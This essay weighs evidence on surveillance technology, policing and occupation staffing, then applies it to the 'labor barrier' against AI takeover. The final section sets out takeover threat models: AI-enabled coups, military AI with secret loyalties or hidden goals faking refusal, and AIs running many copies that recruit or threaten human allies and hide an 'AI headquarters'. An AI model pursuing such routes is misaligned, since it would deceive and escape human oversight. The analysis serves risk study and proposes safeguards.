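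*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that the cameras have an effect of their own. It combines almost three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. Local governments bought more facial-recognition software and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

Measuring whether the software then prevented protests is harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it seem to cause unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which local officials can't control. Weather favorable to protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the software than in places that had bought less. This suggests that the software deters protest, although police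 in those places may also have become better at keeping protests out of the news.

The main results concern purchases, unrest and innovation by AI companies, so they don't show how much police labor the software saves. Even if police hired fewer patrol officers after a purchase, they might have hired others to check matches and maintain cameras. Hiring figures could also miss some savings. If the software prevents a protest, the police who would have broken it up are free for other work, even though the force may stay the same size.

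## Do cameras and predictive software let police forces shrink?

Researchers have tested police technology more rigorously in Western cities, sometimes with random assignment, than in Xinjiang or in war. They found that cameras reduce some crimes and software can sometimes help police choose where to patrol. But the main studies didn't test whether a police force could shrink, because they kept the number of officers about the same or gave officers extra work.

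A technology can lower crime without saving any police labor. Suppose a town has 100 officers and 1,000 burglaries a year, and cameras cut the burglaries to 870. The town still employs 100 officers, plus the people who monitor the cameras. To find out whether cameras can replace officers, researchers would have to install the cameras, remove some officers and see whether burglaries stayed at 1,000. Without such a test, the evidence about manpower has to come from what officers did in each study.

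### Cameras and the people who watch them

The criminologist Eric Piza and three colleagues reviewed 40 years of research on closed-circuit television (CCTV). The studies compared the change in crime in places that got cameras with the change in similar places that didn't. Across 76 studies, cameras reduced crime by an average of 13 percent, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018). Welsh and Farrington's earlier review, *Public Area CCTV and Crime Prevention* (2009), found a 16 percent reduction.

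Cameras worked best in car parks, where crime fell by 37 percent in the newer review and 51 percent in the older one. They had a smaller effect in residential areas and no clear effect on violent crime. A car park is easy to watch because it is small and has few entrances. Some schemes there also added better lighting or security guards, so the cameras may not explain the whole drop.

The Crime and Justice Research Alliance, summarizing the newer review, reports larger effects where operators actively watched the cameras and where police combined cameras with several other measures. Keeping one operator watching day and night takes more than four full-time employees.

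Piza and colleagues tested cameras combined with patrols in a randomized trial in Newark, New Jersey. The city already had cameras, but operators often had to wait for a free patrol car when they saw something. For the trial, the police assigned an extra operator to some of the cameras, along with two patrol cars that responded only to what that operator saw. Violent crime and disorder fell compared with areas where the cameras had no extra staff. Both groups had cameras, so the improvement came from the additional people, which makes the cameras and the officers complements in Cotra's terms.

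### How software forecasts crime

Place-based forecasting divides a city into small squares and estimates the risk of crime in each. One model, called ETAS, comes from the study of earthquakes. An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary does the same, because burglars often return to places they know. In simplified form, the expected number of crimes per day in a square is

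λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's background rate, and the sum runs over earlier crimes in the square, where tᵢ is the date of each. Each crime triggers θ further crimes on average, and ω sets how quickly the extra risk fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.01 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. Right after a burglary, the expected rate jumps from 0.01 to 0.04 a day, and ten days later it has fallen to 0.021. The software ranks all the squares by expected rate and gives officers a map of the riskiest ones to patrol. Even with a good forecast, a flagged square will usually have no burglary that day, because a rate of 0.04 means only about a 4 percent chance of one.

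Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the predictive software ETAS in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Each day, officers received a map made by either the software or the department's crime analysts, chosen at random, without knowing which. At average patrol levels, the software's maps led to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, a fall of 7.4 percent, according to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Police Patrolling with Predictive Models vs. Crime Analysts*. The analysts' maps had no statistically significant effect. Independent replication matters because Mohler and another researcher on the study co-founded PredPol, the company that sold the software.

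In this trial the software took over part of the analysts' job but none of the patrolling. Officers visited the squares when they had time between calls. If the software's maps prevent twice as much crime per hour of patrol as the analysts' maps, a department could get the same results with half the patrol time. It would still need as many officers to answer calls.

### Shreveport and Philadelphia

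Later experiments were less encouraging. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) studied a program in Louisiana. Every month a statistical model used past crimes, juvenile arrest records and disorder calls to identify small areas at high risk of property crime, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Micro Places*. Three districts sent special patrols to those areas, while three others sent theirs to hot spots on ordinary crime maps.

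Hunt and colleagues found no statistical evidence that the forecasts reduced crime. With only six districts, the study could easily have missed a small effect. According to the National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, the researchers want future trials to check whether forecasts send officers to different places than hot-spot maps do. If both send officers to the same places, the software can't save more patrols than an ordinary map would.

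In Philadelphia, Ratcliffe and colleagues varied what the police did with the forecasts. They randomly assigned 20 districts to four groups:

- Officers heard about the high-risk squares at roll call.
- A marked police car concentrated on those squares.
- A plain-clothes crew in an unmarked car did the same.
- Officers worked as usual, without the forecasts.

Property crime in the squares with marked cars was 31 percent lower than expected. This result is statistically weak because the squares were very small and had very few crimes. The researchers also thought the effect was probably too small to change crime across a district or the city. No other group had a meaningful reduction. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates such programs, the experiment as a whole didn't have its intended effects.

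Telling officers about the forecasts took almost no extra labor but didn't reduce crime. The approach that may have reduced crime took a car and its crew away from other duties.

### One crime in 236 predictions

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions that software made for Plainfield, New Jersey, between February 25 and December 18, 2018, with crimes later reported to the police. It used only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so patrols couldn't have prevented the predicted crimes. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a crime of the predicted type. The success rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries.

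Even a useful forecast can be wrong most of the time, so these rates are not as bad as they sound. A fair test would compare the software's predictions with squares chosen at random or by an experienced officer. But the rates can be used to estimate the labor needed to act on the predictions. The software made about 80 of these predictions a day. If an officer spent 15 minutes at each place, the visits would take 20 hours a day, and a predicted crime would occur at one of the places about every three days, or once for roughly every 60 hours of patrol. Some visits might deter an offender, but a department short of officers would have trouble making them all.

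### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to find wanted people in crowds. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares those faces with a watchlist of about 17,000 to 18,000 people. The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* describes what happened after two alerts in May 2026. After the first, which went to an officer in a control van, local officers briefly questioned a man and let him go. Half an hour later, after the second, two officers handcuffed another man and waited with him until a police van came to take him into custody.

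The table uses annual figures from Jacques (2025), *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, and sums of the entries in the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The figures for the Croydon trial, which overlaps with the 2026 row, come from the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

| | Deployments | Faces scanned | Alerts | Arrests | Arrests per deployment |
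|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024–September 2025 | 203 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 962 | 4.7 |
| January–August 2026 | 240 | about 4 million | 2,372 | 1,230 | 5.1 |
| Croydon, fixed cameras, October 2025–March 2026 | 24 | over 470,000 | not given | 173 | 7.2 |

No police force could check four million faces against 18,000 photographs by hand. The software also wastes little of officers' time, since the Met confirmed only 13 false alerts in the first eight months of 2026. Border sensors, which animals and wind can set off, have a much worse record. Slightly more than half of the Met's alerts led to an arrest.

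But the Met made more arrests mainly because it increased its deployments from about 17 a month to 30. Arrests per deployment barely rose, and without eight long deployments at the Notting Hill Carnival, the 2026 average would be 4.7 per deployment, the same as the year before.

The Met's record doesn't include the number of officers at each deployment. If each one took ten officers six hours, including time to set up, each arrest took about 12 hours of police work. Tracing a wanted person who has moved and avoids the police could easily take longer, so facial recognition may well save labor on this task. To settle the question, the Met would need to publish the hours its officers spend on facial recognition and on tracing people without it. Police forces may not have this information. Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports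 that, according to the police inspectorate, British forces don't collect the data needed to judge how well facial recognition works in investigations.

### Cameras that need officers nearby

In Croydon, south London, the Met mounted 15 cameras on lampposts and other street furniture instead of using vans. Officers monitored the video remotely, which freed the vans for elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon* reports the Met's claim that the mounted cameras more than halved the average time to find a wanted person compared with van deployments.

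The Met switches on the Croydon cameras only when officers are there to respond. An alert would be of little use if nobody could stop the person before he walked away. So the fixed cameras can replace the van, and perhaps the people who operate it, but not the officers on the street.

Crime in the area fell by 10.5 percent from the same period a year earlier. The Met presents this as evidence that the cameras work, but it gives no figure for a similar area without them. It also chose Croydon partly because the area had a lot of crime, and unusually high crime often falls again without any new technology.

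Results elsewhere have been much worse. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 to scan more than 500,000 faces and made no arrests directly from facial recognition. At the Met's 2026 rate, that many faces would have produced about 150 arrests. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) records that on December 12, 2025, police in central Manchester scanned 40,766 faces, got 15 alerts and made one arrest. The arrest rate evidently depends on where police put the cameras and whom they are looking for.

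The Met has also trained 100 officers to use facial recognition on their phones, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. As with Israel's Blue Wolf app, someone has to take each photograph. Met officers must also first try other reasonable ways to identify the person, which limits how often the app can save time.

### Fewer officers and more technology

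The Metropolitan Police has expanded facial recognition while preparing to lose 1,700 officers and staff, Computer Weekly reports. The force is making the cuts because of its budget and doesn't claim that the cameras will do the lost employees' work. Commissioner Mark Rowley says in the Met's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* that the technology is "supporting officers - not replacing them."

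At the 2026 pace, the cameras lead to about 1,850 arrests a year, or roughly one for every lost post. To make up for the cuts, each arrest would have to save an implausible amount of labor, nearly a full year of one person's work.

The Met also plans to use more drones, according to Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). Some American departments already send a drone to emergency calls ahead of officers, which is known as "drone as first responder". Chula Vista, California, began this in 2018. A pilot at a police building flies the drone to the address and describes the scene to the officers on their way. If the video shows nothing is wrong, the dispatcher can cancel the patrol car.

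Police drones save labor most clearly when they make patrols unnecessary, but a department has to cancel many patrols to save time overall. Suppose a flight takes 20 minutes of a pilot's time, while a patrol takes two officers 30 minutes each. The department breaks even if one flight in three replaces a patrol. If only one in five does, 1,000 flights save 200 hours of patrol but take 333 hours of piloting. With software that let each pilot fly three drones at once, the piloting would take 111 hours, and the department would save 89 hours overall.

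Police departments can overstate the labour drones save if they count every patrol they cancel after sending a drone, because some callers would have phoned back to say they no longer needed help. A fair test would be to send drones to randomly chosen calls, then compare the total hours officers, pilots and technicians work with and without drones.

### From a city to an occupation

Facial recognition should identify people about as well in an occupied city as in London, if the occupier has good photographs and residents don't cover their faces. But an occupied city would lack several of the conditions that make police technology useful in an ordinary one.

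Crime forecasts depend on victims reporting crimes. People who hate or fear an occupier often won't call its police, so the software would learn mostly from what soldiers happened to see on patrol and would direct patrols back to the same places.

The studies of CCTV are also a poor guide to armed resistance. Cameras reduced crime most in car parks, where a thief who feels watched can leave, and had no clear effect on violent crime. Unlike most car thieves, an armed group may attack the cameras, as Hamas did with drones on October 7.

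The largest difference is probably the labor each alert would take. The Met's watchlist equals about 0.2 percent of London's population, and two officers can usually stop someone safely. Suppose an occupier listed 2 percent of a city's residents and sent eight soldiers to each alert, because a smaller group might be ambushed. If it scanned as many faces as the Met did from January to August 2026, it could expect about 24,000 alerts. At half an hour per alert, soldiers would spend about 95,000 hours responding, compared with about 2,400 hours for the London police.

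## What work does an occupier have besides coercion?

Besides finding and arresting people, running an occupied country means keeping the water flowing, paying teachers, registering births and trying ordinary thieves. Local people usually keep doing most of this work after an invasion, so a few thousand foreign administrators can supervise a country of many millions. If the local staff flee, refuse to work or lose their jobs, the occupier has to replace them or let the service fail. Software can do much of the paperwork, but it can't yet repair a power line or examine a patient.

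### What an occupier has to run

The last column of the table is a judgment about an occupier that wants control but doesn't care about the inhabitants' welfare or what they produce.

| Task | Main work | Could an indifferent occupier drop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil courts | Hearing disputes, enforcing judgments | Mostly |
| Registries | Recording births, deaths, property and identity | All but identity records |
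| Taxes and public pay | Collecting money, paying staff | Only if it pays its helpers another way |
| Water and power | Operating and repairing plants, pipes and lines | Only where its own forces don't need them |
| Food | Importing, storing and distributing it | Yes, if it accepts famine |
| Schools | Teaching | Yes |
| Clinics | Treating patients, preventing epidemics | Mostly, though disease can reach its troops |
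| Ordinary policing | Patrolling, investigating crimes | Mostly |

*Hague Convention IV* (1907) requires an occupier to restore public order and safety as far as possible and to respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented. The authoritative French text has "public life" where the English has "safety", which suggests a broader duty. An occupier that collects the state's taxes must fund the territory's administration to the same extent as the government it displaced. It may use public buildings, farms and forests but must preserve them.

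The *Geneva Convention (IV)* of 1949 adds duties toward civilians. As far as its means allow, the occupier must provide food and medical supplies and maintain hospitals and public health "with the cooperation of national and local authorities". It must also help schools and children's homes keep working. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* also lists clothing, bedding and shelter. The convention lets an occupier dismiss public officials but forbids it to punish officials who stop work for reasons of conscience. Its drafters evidently expected most local staff to stay.

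Control alone requires less work than these duties do, but even an occupier that is indifferent to the population's welfare needs local helpers. Nazi Germany planned to let millions of people starve in the occupied Soviet Union, and it still relied on local mayors and, by the end of 1942, roughly 300,000 auxiliary police.

### Germany after 1945

The American military government in Germany had 12,000 personnel, according to HistoryNet. The American zone had about 17 million people, so there were 0.7 administrators per 1,000 inhabitants, about a third of the Constabulary's ratio. The military government's planners had expected to take over a working civil government, but German state and local government collapsed as the Allies advanced.

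In Germany, the Americans appointed mayors, swore in police and gradually handed over the work to the Germans. Ziemke (1975), in *The U.S. Army in the Occupation of Germany 1944-1946*, reports that by the end of June 1946, little more than a year after the surrender, the field detachments were much smaller, partly civilian, and limited to observing and advising German agencies.

*Winter*, a chapter of the same history, describes how the Americans and German authorities divided the work over the preceding winter. The zone was expecting more than two million Germans expelled from eastern Europe. German authorities had to house and feed them, and the Americans checked that they did. The Americans also set up community kitchens, which in Bavaria could serve 4.5 million meals a month.

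But German administrators couldn't make up the zone's food shortage themselves. The official ration of 1,550 calories a day depended on American imports, and by early March 1946 the imported stocks were barely enough for another 60 days.

The Americans also used German officials to help keep order. In October 1945 they decided to warn these officials, up to the heads of the state governments, that the officials and their communities would be held responsible for attacks on the occupation forces. Such threats work best where officials have some authority over their neighbors and few people are ready to keep fighting.

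### Iraq in 2003 and 2004

The United States expected to find a working government in Iraq too. Dobbins (2009), in *Occupying Iraq*, reports that the planners meant to replace the ministers and a few senior members of Saddam Hussein's Ba'ath party while the civil servants carried on. But after Baghdad fell in April 2003, looting and fires destroyed 17 of the 20 ministry buildings the Americans intended to reopen. Most of the senior officials disappeared, and looters methodically destroyed files and databases. In mid-May no ministry was working at more than 40 percent of capacity.

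The Coalition Provisional Authority (CPA), the American-led body that governed Iraq from May 2003 to June 2004, then dismissed many of the remaining managers. Its first order barred the top four ranks of the Ba'ath party from public jobs. The CPA estimated that this affected 20,000 people, while Jay Garner, who had run the reconstruction office that preceded the CPA, put the number closer to 50,000. The CPA also dissolved the army, which had employed several hundred thousand people.

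Germany's purge had been proportionally much larger, affecting 2.5 percent of the population in the American zone, compared with 0.08 to 0.2 percent in Iraq. So a large purge doesn't have to leave a country ungovernable. But the Americans had far more of their own administrators in Germany than in Iraq, and no insurgents were attacking the Germans who worked for them.

The CPA never filled its posts. In January 2004, 675 of 1,448 were empty. In September 2003, the regional offices had only 30 people in 296 posts. An adviser who joined the team at the Interior Ministry in December 2003 found barely two dozen people and six working computers. The team at the Justice Ministry never had more than six civilian lawyers at a time.

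| | Germany, American zone | Iraq | Occupied Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupier's administrators | 12,000 | 773 | No reliable total |
| Inhabitants | about 17 million | about 25 million | several million |
| Administrators per 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.03 | Unknown |
| Who did most of the work | German officials | Iraqi civil servants | Probably local staff |

The figure for Iraq is too low because it leaves out contractors and the soldiers who set up local councils. The CPA itself didn't know how many staff it had. The deputy head of its Washington office told Dobbins that people sometimes simply turned up in Baghdad or left. Even if the true number was five times as high, Iraq would still have had less than a quarter as many administrators per inhabitant as the American zone.

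Services recovered mainly where Iraqis could return to work. Nearly all the hospitals were open by early July 2003, though many provided less care than before the war. The largest item in the CPA's draft budget for the rest of the year was $990 million for salaries. The CPA also decided to reinstate several thousand teachers it had dismissed as Ba'athists.

Restoring electricity was harder. National output rose from 500 megawatts in early May to a peak of 4,518 in October, slightly above the prewar level, then fell when plants closed for maintenance. In February 2004 only four people were handling the contracts for spare parts, although the CPA had promised nine, and the delay threatened the summer's supply. Software might have sped up that paperwork considerably, but it couldn't have put back up the 623 high-voltage towers that were down in August 2003 or protected the Russian technicians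 whom insurgents killed in May 2004.

Failing to provide a service can also increase the need for soldiers. The governor of Karbala warned the CPA that the young men in the Mahdi Army, a militia opposed to the occupation, had lost their jobs when power shortages closed the factories. He had a reason to ask for more electricity, but American officers in other provinces gave similar warnings. An occupier that dropped every task it considered unnecessary might therefore need more troops.

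### Occupied Ukraine since 2022

Russia claims to have annexed four Ukrainian regions and governs the parts it holds as its own territory. The law of occupation forbids this because an occupier doesn't acquire sovereignty, as the Swedish aid organization Diakonia explains.

In 2022 Russia put local collaborators in charge of occupied areas of Ukraine and brought in its own officials to work with them. Volodymyr Saldo, a former mayor of Kherson, became head of the occupied part of Kherson Oblast, and Sergei Yeliseyev, an official from the Russian region of Kaliningrad, ran its government. Russia also sent police from other regions to the occupied areas and offered teachers bonuses to move there.

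No reliable public count of these people exists, but imported teachers can't have run the schools alone in the first year. The Washington Post reported in July 2022 that about 250 Russian teachers had signed up. With 15 pupils each, they could have taught 3,750 of the hundreds of thousands of children in the occupied areas. Russia recruited more teachers later, but it also pressed Ukrainian teachers to return to work and teach the Russian curriculum.

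Issuing passports takes less labor. In March 2025 Russia's interior minister said that 3.5 million people in the four regions had received them. If each passport took an hour of an official's time (an invented figure), issuing them all over three years would have required fewer than 700 full-time officials. Residents need Russian papers to get pensions, medical care and many jobs, so officials can wait for most of them to apply. The Hague rules forbid an occupier to compel people to swear allegiance, and new Russian citizens have to take an oath.

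The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant shows how hard it can be to replace skilled workers. It had about 11,500 employees before the invasion. In February 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported 4,500, including people sent from Russia, after the Russian operator barred those who refused to sign contracts with it. The plant had stopped generating electricity in September 2022. Fighting had damaged its power lines, and a destroyed dam later deprived it of its main source of cooling water, so the smaller staff wasn't the only reason it wasn't producing power. But the agency repeatedly expressed concern about whether the plant had enough qualified people.

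### Why the head count depends on cooperation

A simple formula gives the number of administrators an occupier has to bring:

imported staff = supervisors + (1 − share of local staff who keep working) × jobs to fill

Suppose a country of 25 million has a million public employees and the occupier uses 5,000 supervisors. The next table shows how many people the occupier has to bring in if it keeps every service, if software removes a fifth of the jobs, or if it keeps only the 100,000 jobs it considers essential. All the inputs are invented.

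| Local staff who keep working | All services | Software removes a fifth of the jobs | Essential jobs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 15,000 | 13,000 | 6,000 |
| 90% | 105,000 | 85,000 | 15,000 |
| 50% | 505,000 | 405,000 | 55,000 |

If 90 percent of the staff keep working, the software reduces the number of administrators the occupier needs by 20,000, while persuading another 9 percent of the staff to work reduces it by 90,000. If only half the staff work, the occupier needs about 500,000 administrators, as many as the troops and police that the counterinsurgency rule gives for a country of this size. Dropping services reduces the number most, but the formula doesn't count the extra troops an angry population might require.

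The formula also assumes that the occupier can't hire other locals to replace those who leave. Occupiers often can, especially for clerical jobs, because people need wages. Engineers, judges and doctors are much harder to replace.

An occupier may have to guard the staff it relies on. Insurgents in Iraq attacked Iraqis who worked for the coalition, and Ukrainian attacks have killed several officials of the Russian occupation. Local employees can also spy on the occupier. A CPA official in Karbala reported that Iranian agents had approached a translator and a receptionist for information about their American colleagues.

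### What software can do

Governments have begun to use AI for office work, and the reported savings so far are modest. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's AI assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That is about 6 percent of a working day, or some 60 posts in an office of 1,000 if managers could combine all the saved minutes. But when the Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial in 2025, it found no robust evidence that the saved time had raised productivity.

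Software saves more when it takes over a whole task. In 2025 a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish public consultation into themes, with results close to those of the officials who checked it. The government estimated that the tool could save 75,000 days of work a year, or about 340 full-time jobs. That would be a large share of the work of sorting consultation responses, but less than 0.1% of the jobs in a civil service of roughly half a million people.

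Registries and payments may be the easiest services to automate fully. In September 2025 Ukraine added an AI assistant to Diia, its public services app. The assistant could issue an income certificate in response to a typed request because the government already had the person's records. An occupier may not get such records. Looters destroyed many government records in Iraq, and Ukraine moved copies of its state data abroad in 2022. Someone then has to register the population again, and many people will avoid registering if they fear what the occupier will do with the information.

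Iraq's food ration shows why a service can be hard to automate even when the calculation is simple. Every Iraqi received the same monthly basket of staples. In 2003 the CPA planned to replace the basket with cash and eventually smart cards. The change would have required more than three million bank accounts and $400 million in cash a month. In a poll, nearly 90 percent of Iraqis preferred the food. CPA advisers warned that even a few missed payments could cause unrest, and the CPA dropped the plan. Modern payment software would make the accounts much easier to set up, but shops would still need food to sell and people would still have to trust that the money would arrive.

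A government also can't safely remove all checks on automated decisions, because some will be wrong. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia used an automated system called Robodebt to calculate whether people had received too much welfare. It averaged their annual income across the year, which gave wrong results for people whose earnings varied, and the government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people. A court case helped end the scheme. An occupier that ignored complaints could automate more decisions with fewer staff, but the errors would harm the inhabitants.

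But most public employees don't spend their day on paperwork. Suppose a power company has 1,000 employees, 250 in offices and 750 in plants or on repair crews. If software did 60 percent of the office work, the company would still need 850 people. Sensors could help the crews find faults faster, but a person would still have to climb the tower to fix them. Nurses and police officers also have to be where the patient or the crime is.

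Other work needs a person mainly because it requires judgment or trust. A program can draft a ruling in a land dispute, but it can't question a neighbor about where the old boundary ran, and the losing family may not accept a decision from the occupier's software. Local judges and village elders can often settle such a dispute without soldiers because both families already know them.

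## Does military automation remove the labor barrier to AI takeover?

An occupier that loses its local staff can bring in people from home, but an AI that tried to rule humanity would have no people of its own. It would have to use machines, get people to work for it, or settle for control that takes less labor. The labor barrier is the argument that it could not get enough labor. In 2026 this argument is still strong against an AI that has to hold a hostile world with machines alone, but it is much weaker if many people obey the AI or it needs to control only a few places.

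### The argument in four steps

1. Keeping humanity under control takes a great deal of physical work, such as patrolling, making arrests, guarding buildings and repairing equipment.
2. People have to do much of that work, because machines can't do it or there are too few of them.
3. People can refuse to work for an AI.
4. An AI that too few people are willing to serve will therefore fail.

People's ability to refuse is a barrier to takeover only if enough of them refuse at about the same time, and occupiers have often found local helpers.

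The table matches the main replies with the premise that each one attacks.

| Reply | Premise it attacks |
|---|---|
| An AI could control a few key sites instead of whole populations | Control takes a great deal of physical work |
| It could kill people instead of ruling them | Control takes a great deal of physical work |
| It could command automated armies | People have to do much of the work |
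| Hostile software could seize robots that already exist | People have to do much of the work |
| It could recruit, pay or threaten people | People can refuse |
| It could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces | People can refuse |

### Soldiers who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that automated forces would remove a ruler's need for human supporters. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots replaced those soldiers, one person might be able to stage a coup alone.

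The argument depends on how soldiers behave during a coup, which Davidson explains in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight their own army, so they try to be on the winning side. Plotters seize a radio station and some important buildings, then announce that the army supports them. If nobody objects, other soldiers start to believe it and go along. A minority can therefore win, and Davidson suggests that a tenth of an automated army would be enough if it were loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing.

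If seizing the US government took a tenth of the roughly 1.3 million full-time American military personnel, it would take 130,000 people. That tenth is Davidson's illustration, not an estimate. Occupying the United States at 20 personnel per 1,000 inhabitants would take about 6.8 million, so seizing the government might take about a fiftieth as many people.

A coup needs few soldiers because everyone else keeps working. The plotters inherit the police, the tax office and the power company. Davidson says one military government in Ghana became so unpopular across society that it gave up power to a more democratic one. He thinks powerful AI could let such a government stay in power by replacing the people who stopped cooperating. But that would require machines that can run a country, which is a far harder task than surrounding its parliament.

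Forethought describes four ways to gain control of automated forces. A leader could insist that they obey him personally, a developer could give them a secret loyalty, hackers could take them over, or someone could secretly build a separate force. Only the last would be possible in a country whose army hadn't widely deployed autonomous weapons.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write mainly about small groups of people who use AI, rather than an AI that acts for itself. They assume AI far beyond today's, which surpasses top experts at weapons design and strategy and can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual laborers. They note that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years. They argue convincingly that soldiers could no longer protect a country by refusing to cooperate if its army had such robots, but their argument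 isn't evidence that armies are close to having them.

The argument also applies to an AI with its own goals. Forethought points out that people might stage a coup with AI that only appears to be loyal, and then lose power to it. Soldiers and officials would only have to accept the person who seemed to be in charge, so the AI wouldn't have to persuade anyone to obey a machine.

Forethought recommends training military AI to refuse illegal orders, dividing command of it among many officers, and buying it from several developers. These measures would give machines some of the ability soldiers have to block a coup. An AI with a hidden goal might only pretend to have learned to refuse, so Forethought also suggests an off switch that doesn't rely on the AI's training.

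### Several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs could defeat humanity by outnumbering people, even without being cleverer than them. Drawing on a report by Cotra about the computing power needed to train and run a human-level AI, he estimated that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to buy or rent more computers.

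Each AI copy could do what a person can do remotely from a computer, but not physical work such as carrying a stretcher. Karnofsky argues that AIs could still get such tasks done by operating robots remotely and recruiting human allies with money, threats or promises. These allies could rent property for an "AI headquarters", where the AIs would run their own servers and build equipment. The site would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not recognize the danger.

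An AI with hundreds of millions of copies of itself could assign one to every drone, which would solve the shortage of operators that has limited drone forces. It would still need people for the physical work. The Guardian reports that a Reaper patrol takes 212 people, including 77 maintenance staff, and the AI would need those 77 even if its copies did every other job.

AI copies would save less labor in an infantry platoon or a prison, where most of the work is physical. Karnofsky's argument relies on robots or human allies to do that work, so it depends partly on people not refusing to help.

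Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND's work on extinction, argues that once people have lost control they will probably never regain it, so the AI could carry out its plans slowly. If so, it could build most of its robots after taking over. But this assumes the AI is already secure, and the labor barrier matters most in the early months, when people could still cut its power or retake its buildings.

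### Could AI keep itself running?

An AI also needs labor to maintain the chips and power plants it runs on. Cotra calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely with the machines it had after every human died. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that such a population might be possible within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In a 2026 exchange with Cotra, Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

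Lee points out that a human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, while robots have difficulty picking things up without crushing them. Cotra suspects that the robots' software limits them more than their bodies do. Engineers could test this by having skilled people control the robots remotely. If a mechanic could repair an engine this way, the robot's hands would be good enough and the software would be the obstacle.

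**Repair.** Human bodies heal small injuries and can work for decades. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week and has to go back to the factory. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If it lasted only one week, it would do about $5,000 of work. An AI that cared more about control than profit could accept that loss, but it would need factories that could replace all its robots every week.

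Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones. His example is Starship, whose sidewalk delivery robots already worked well when he wrote about them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. Cotra asks whether a steady doubling of production would justify extrapolating to very large numbers. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production grows, but he doesn't think reliability improves predictably in the same way.

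**Tacit knowledge.** Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know settings and fixes that are hard to write down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because that would be profitable, and that a more capable AI could relearn much of it by trial and error. Lee's example is most persuasive if AI takes over suddenly, because a company that automated its factory over ten years would have time to record what its workers knew.

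Cotra's forecast also depends on which work is automated first. In another Planned Obsolescence essay, she expects AI to automate AI research first and to produce systems that learn physical skills from far less data. The remaining work would then mainly be building enough robots and deploying them widely enough. If AI research doesn't speed up that much, Lee's experience with delivery robots and self-driving cars is a better guide.

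An AI could take power long before it was self-sufficient. Every government depends on the labor of the people it rules, and Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks. An AI would need to be self-sufficient only if it meant to kill everyone or if people everywhere stopped working for it.

### Cameras and earpieces

Until robots can do all the physical work, AI might direct people to do it. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. The AI would supply the expertise, so an untrained person might replace a trained mechanic who refused to work. But instructions can't replace every skill, since a beginner who is told how to weld still welds badly.

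Lee thinks this could work a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Cotra suggests a few thousand people might be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are spread around the world. If a robot at a mine in Chile gets stuck, someone has to be there to free it.

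The number of human workers an AI would need matters because it would have to win them over. If it needed 1,000, one willing person in eight million would be enough. If it needed ten million, it would have to win over one person in 800, which is closer to building a mass movement. Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, and she wants researchers to map these jobs and track the number over time.

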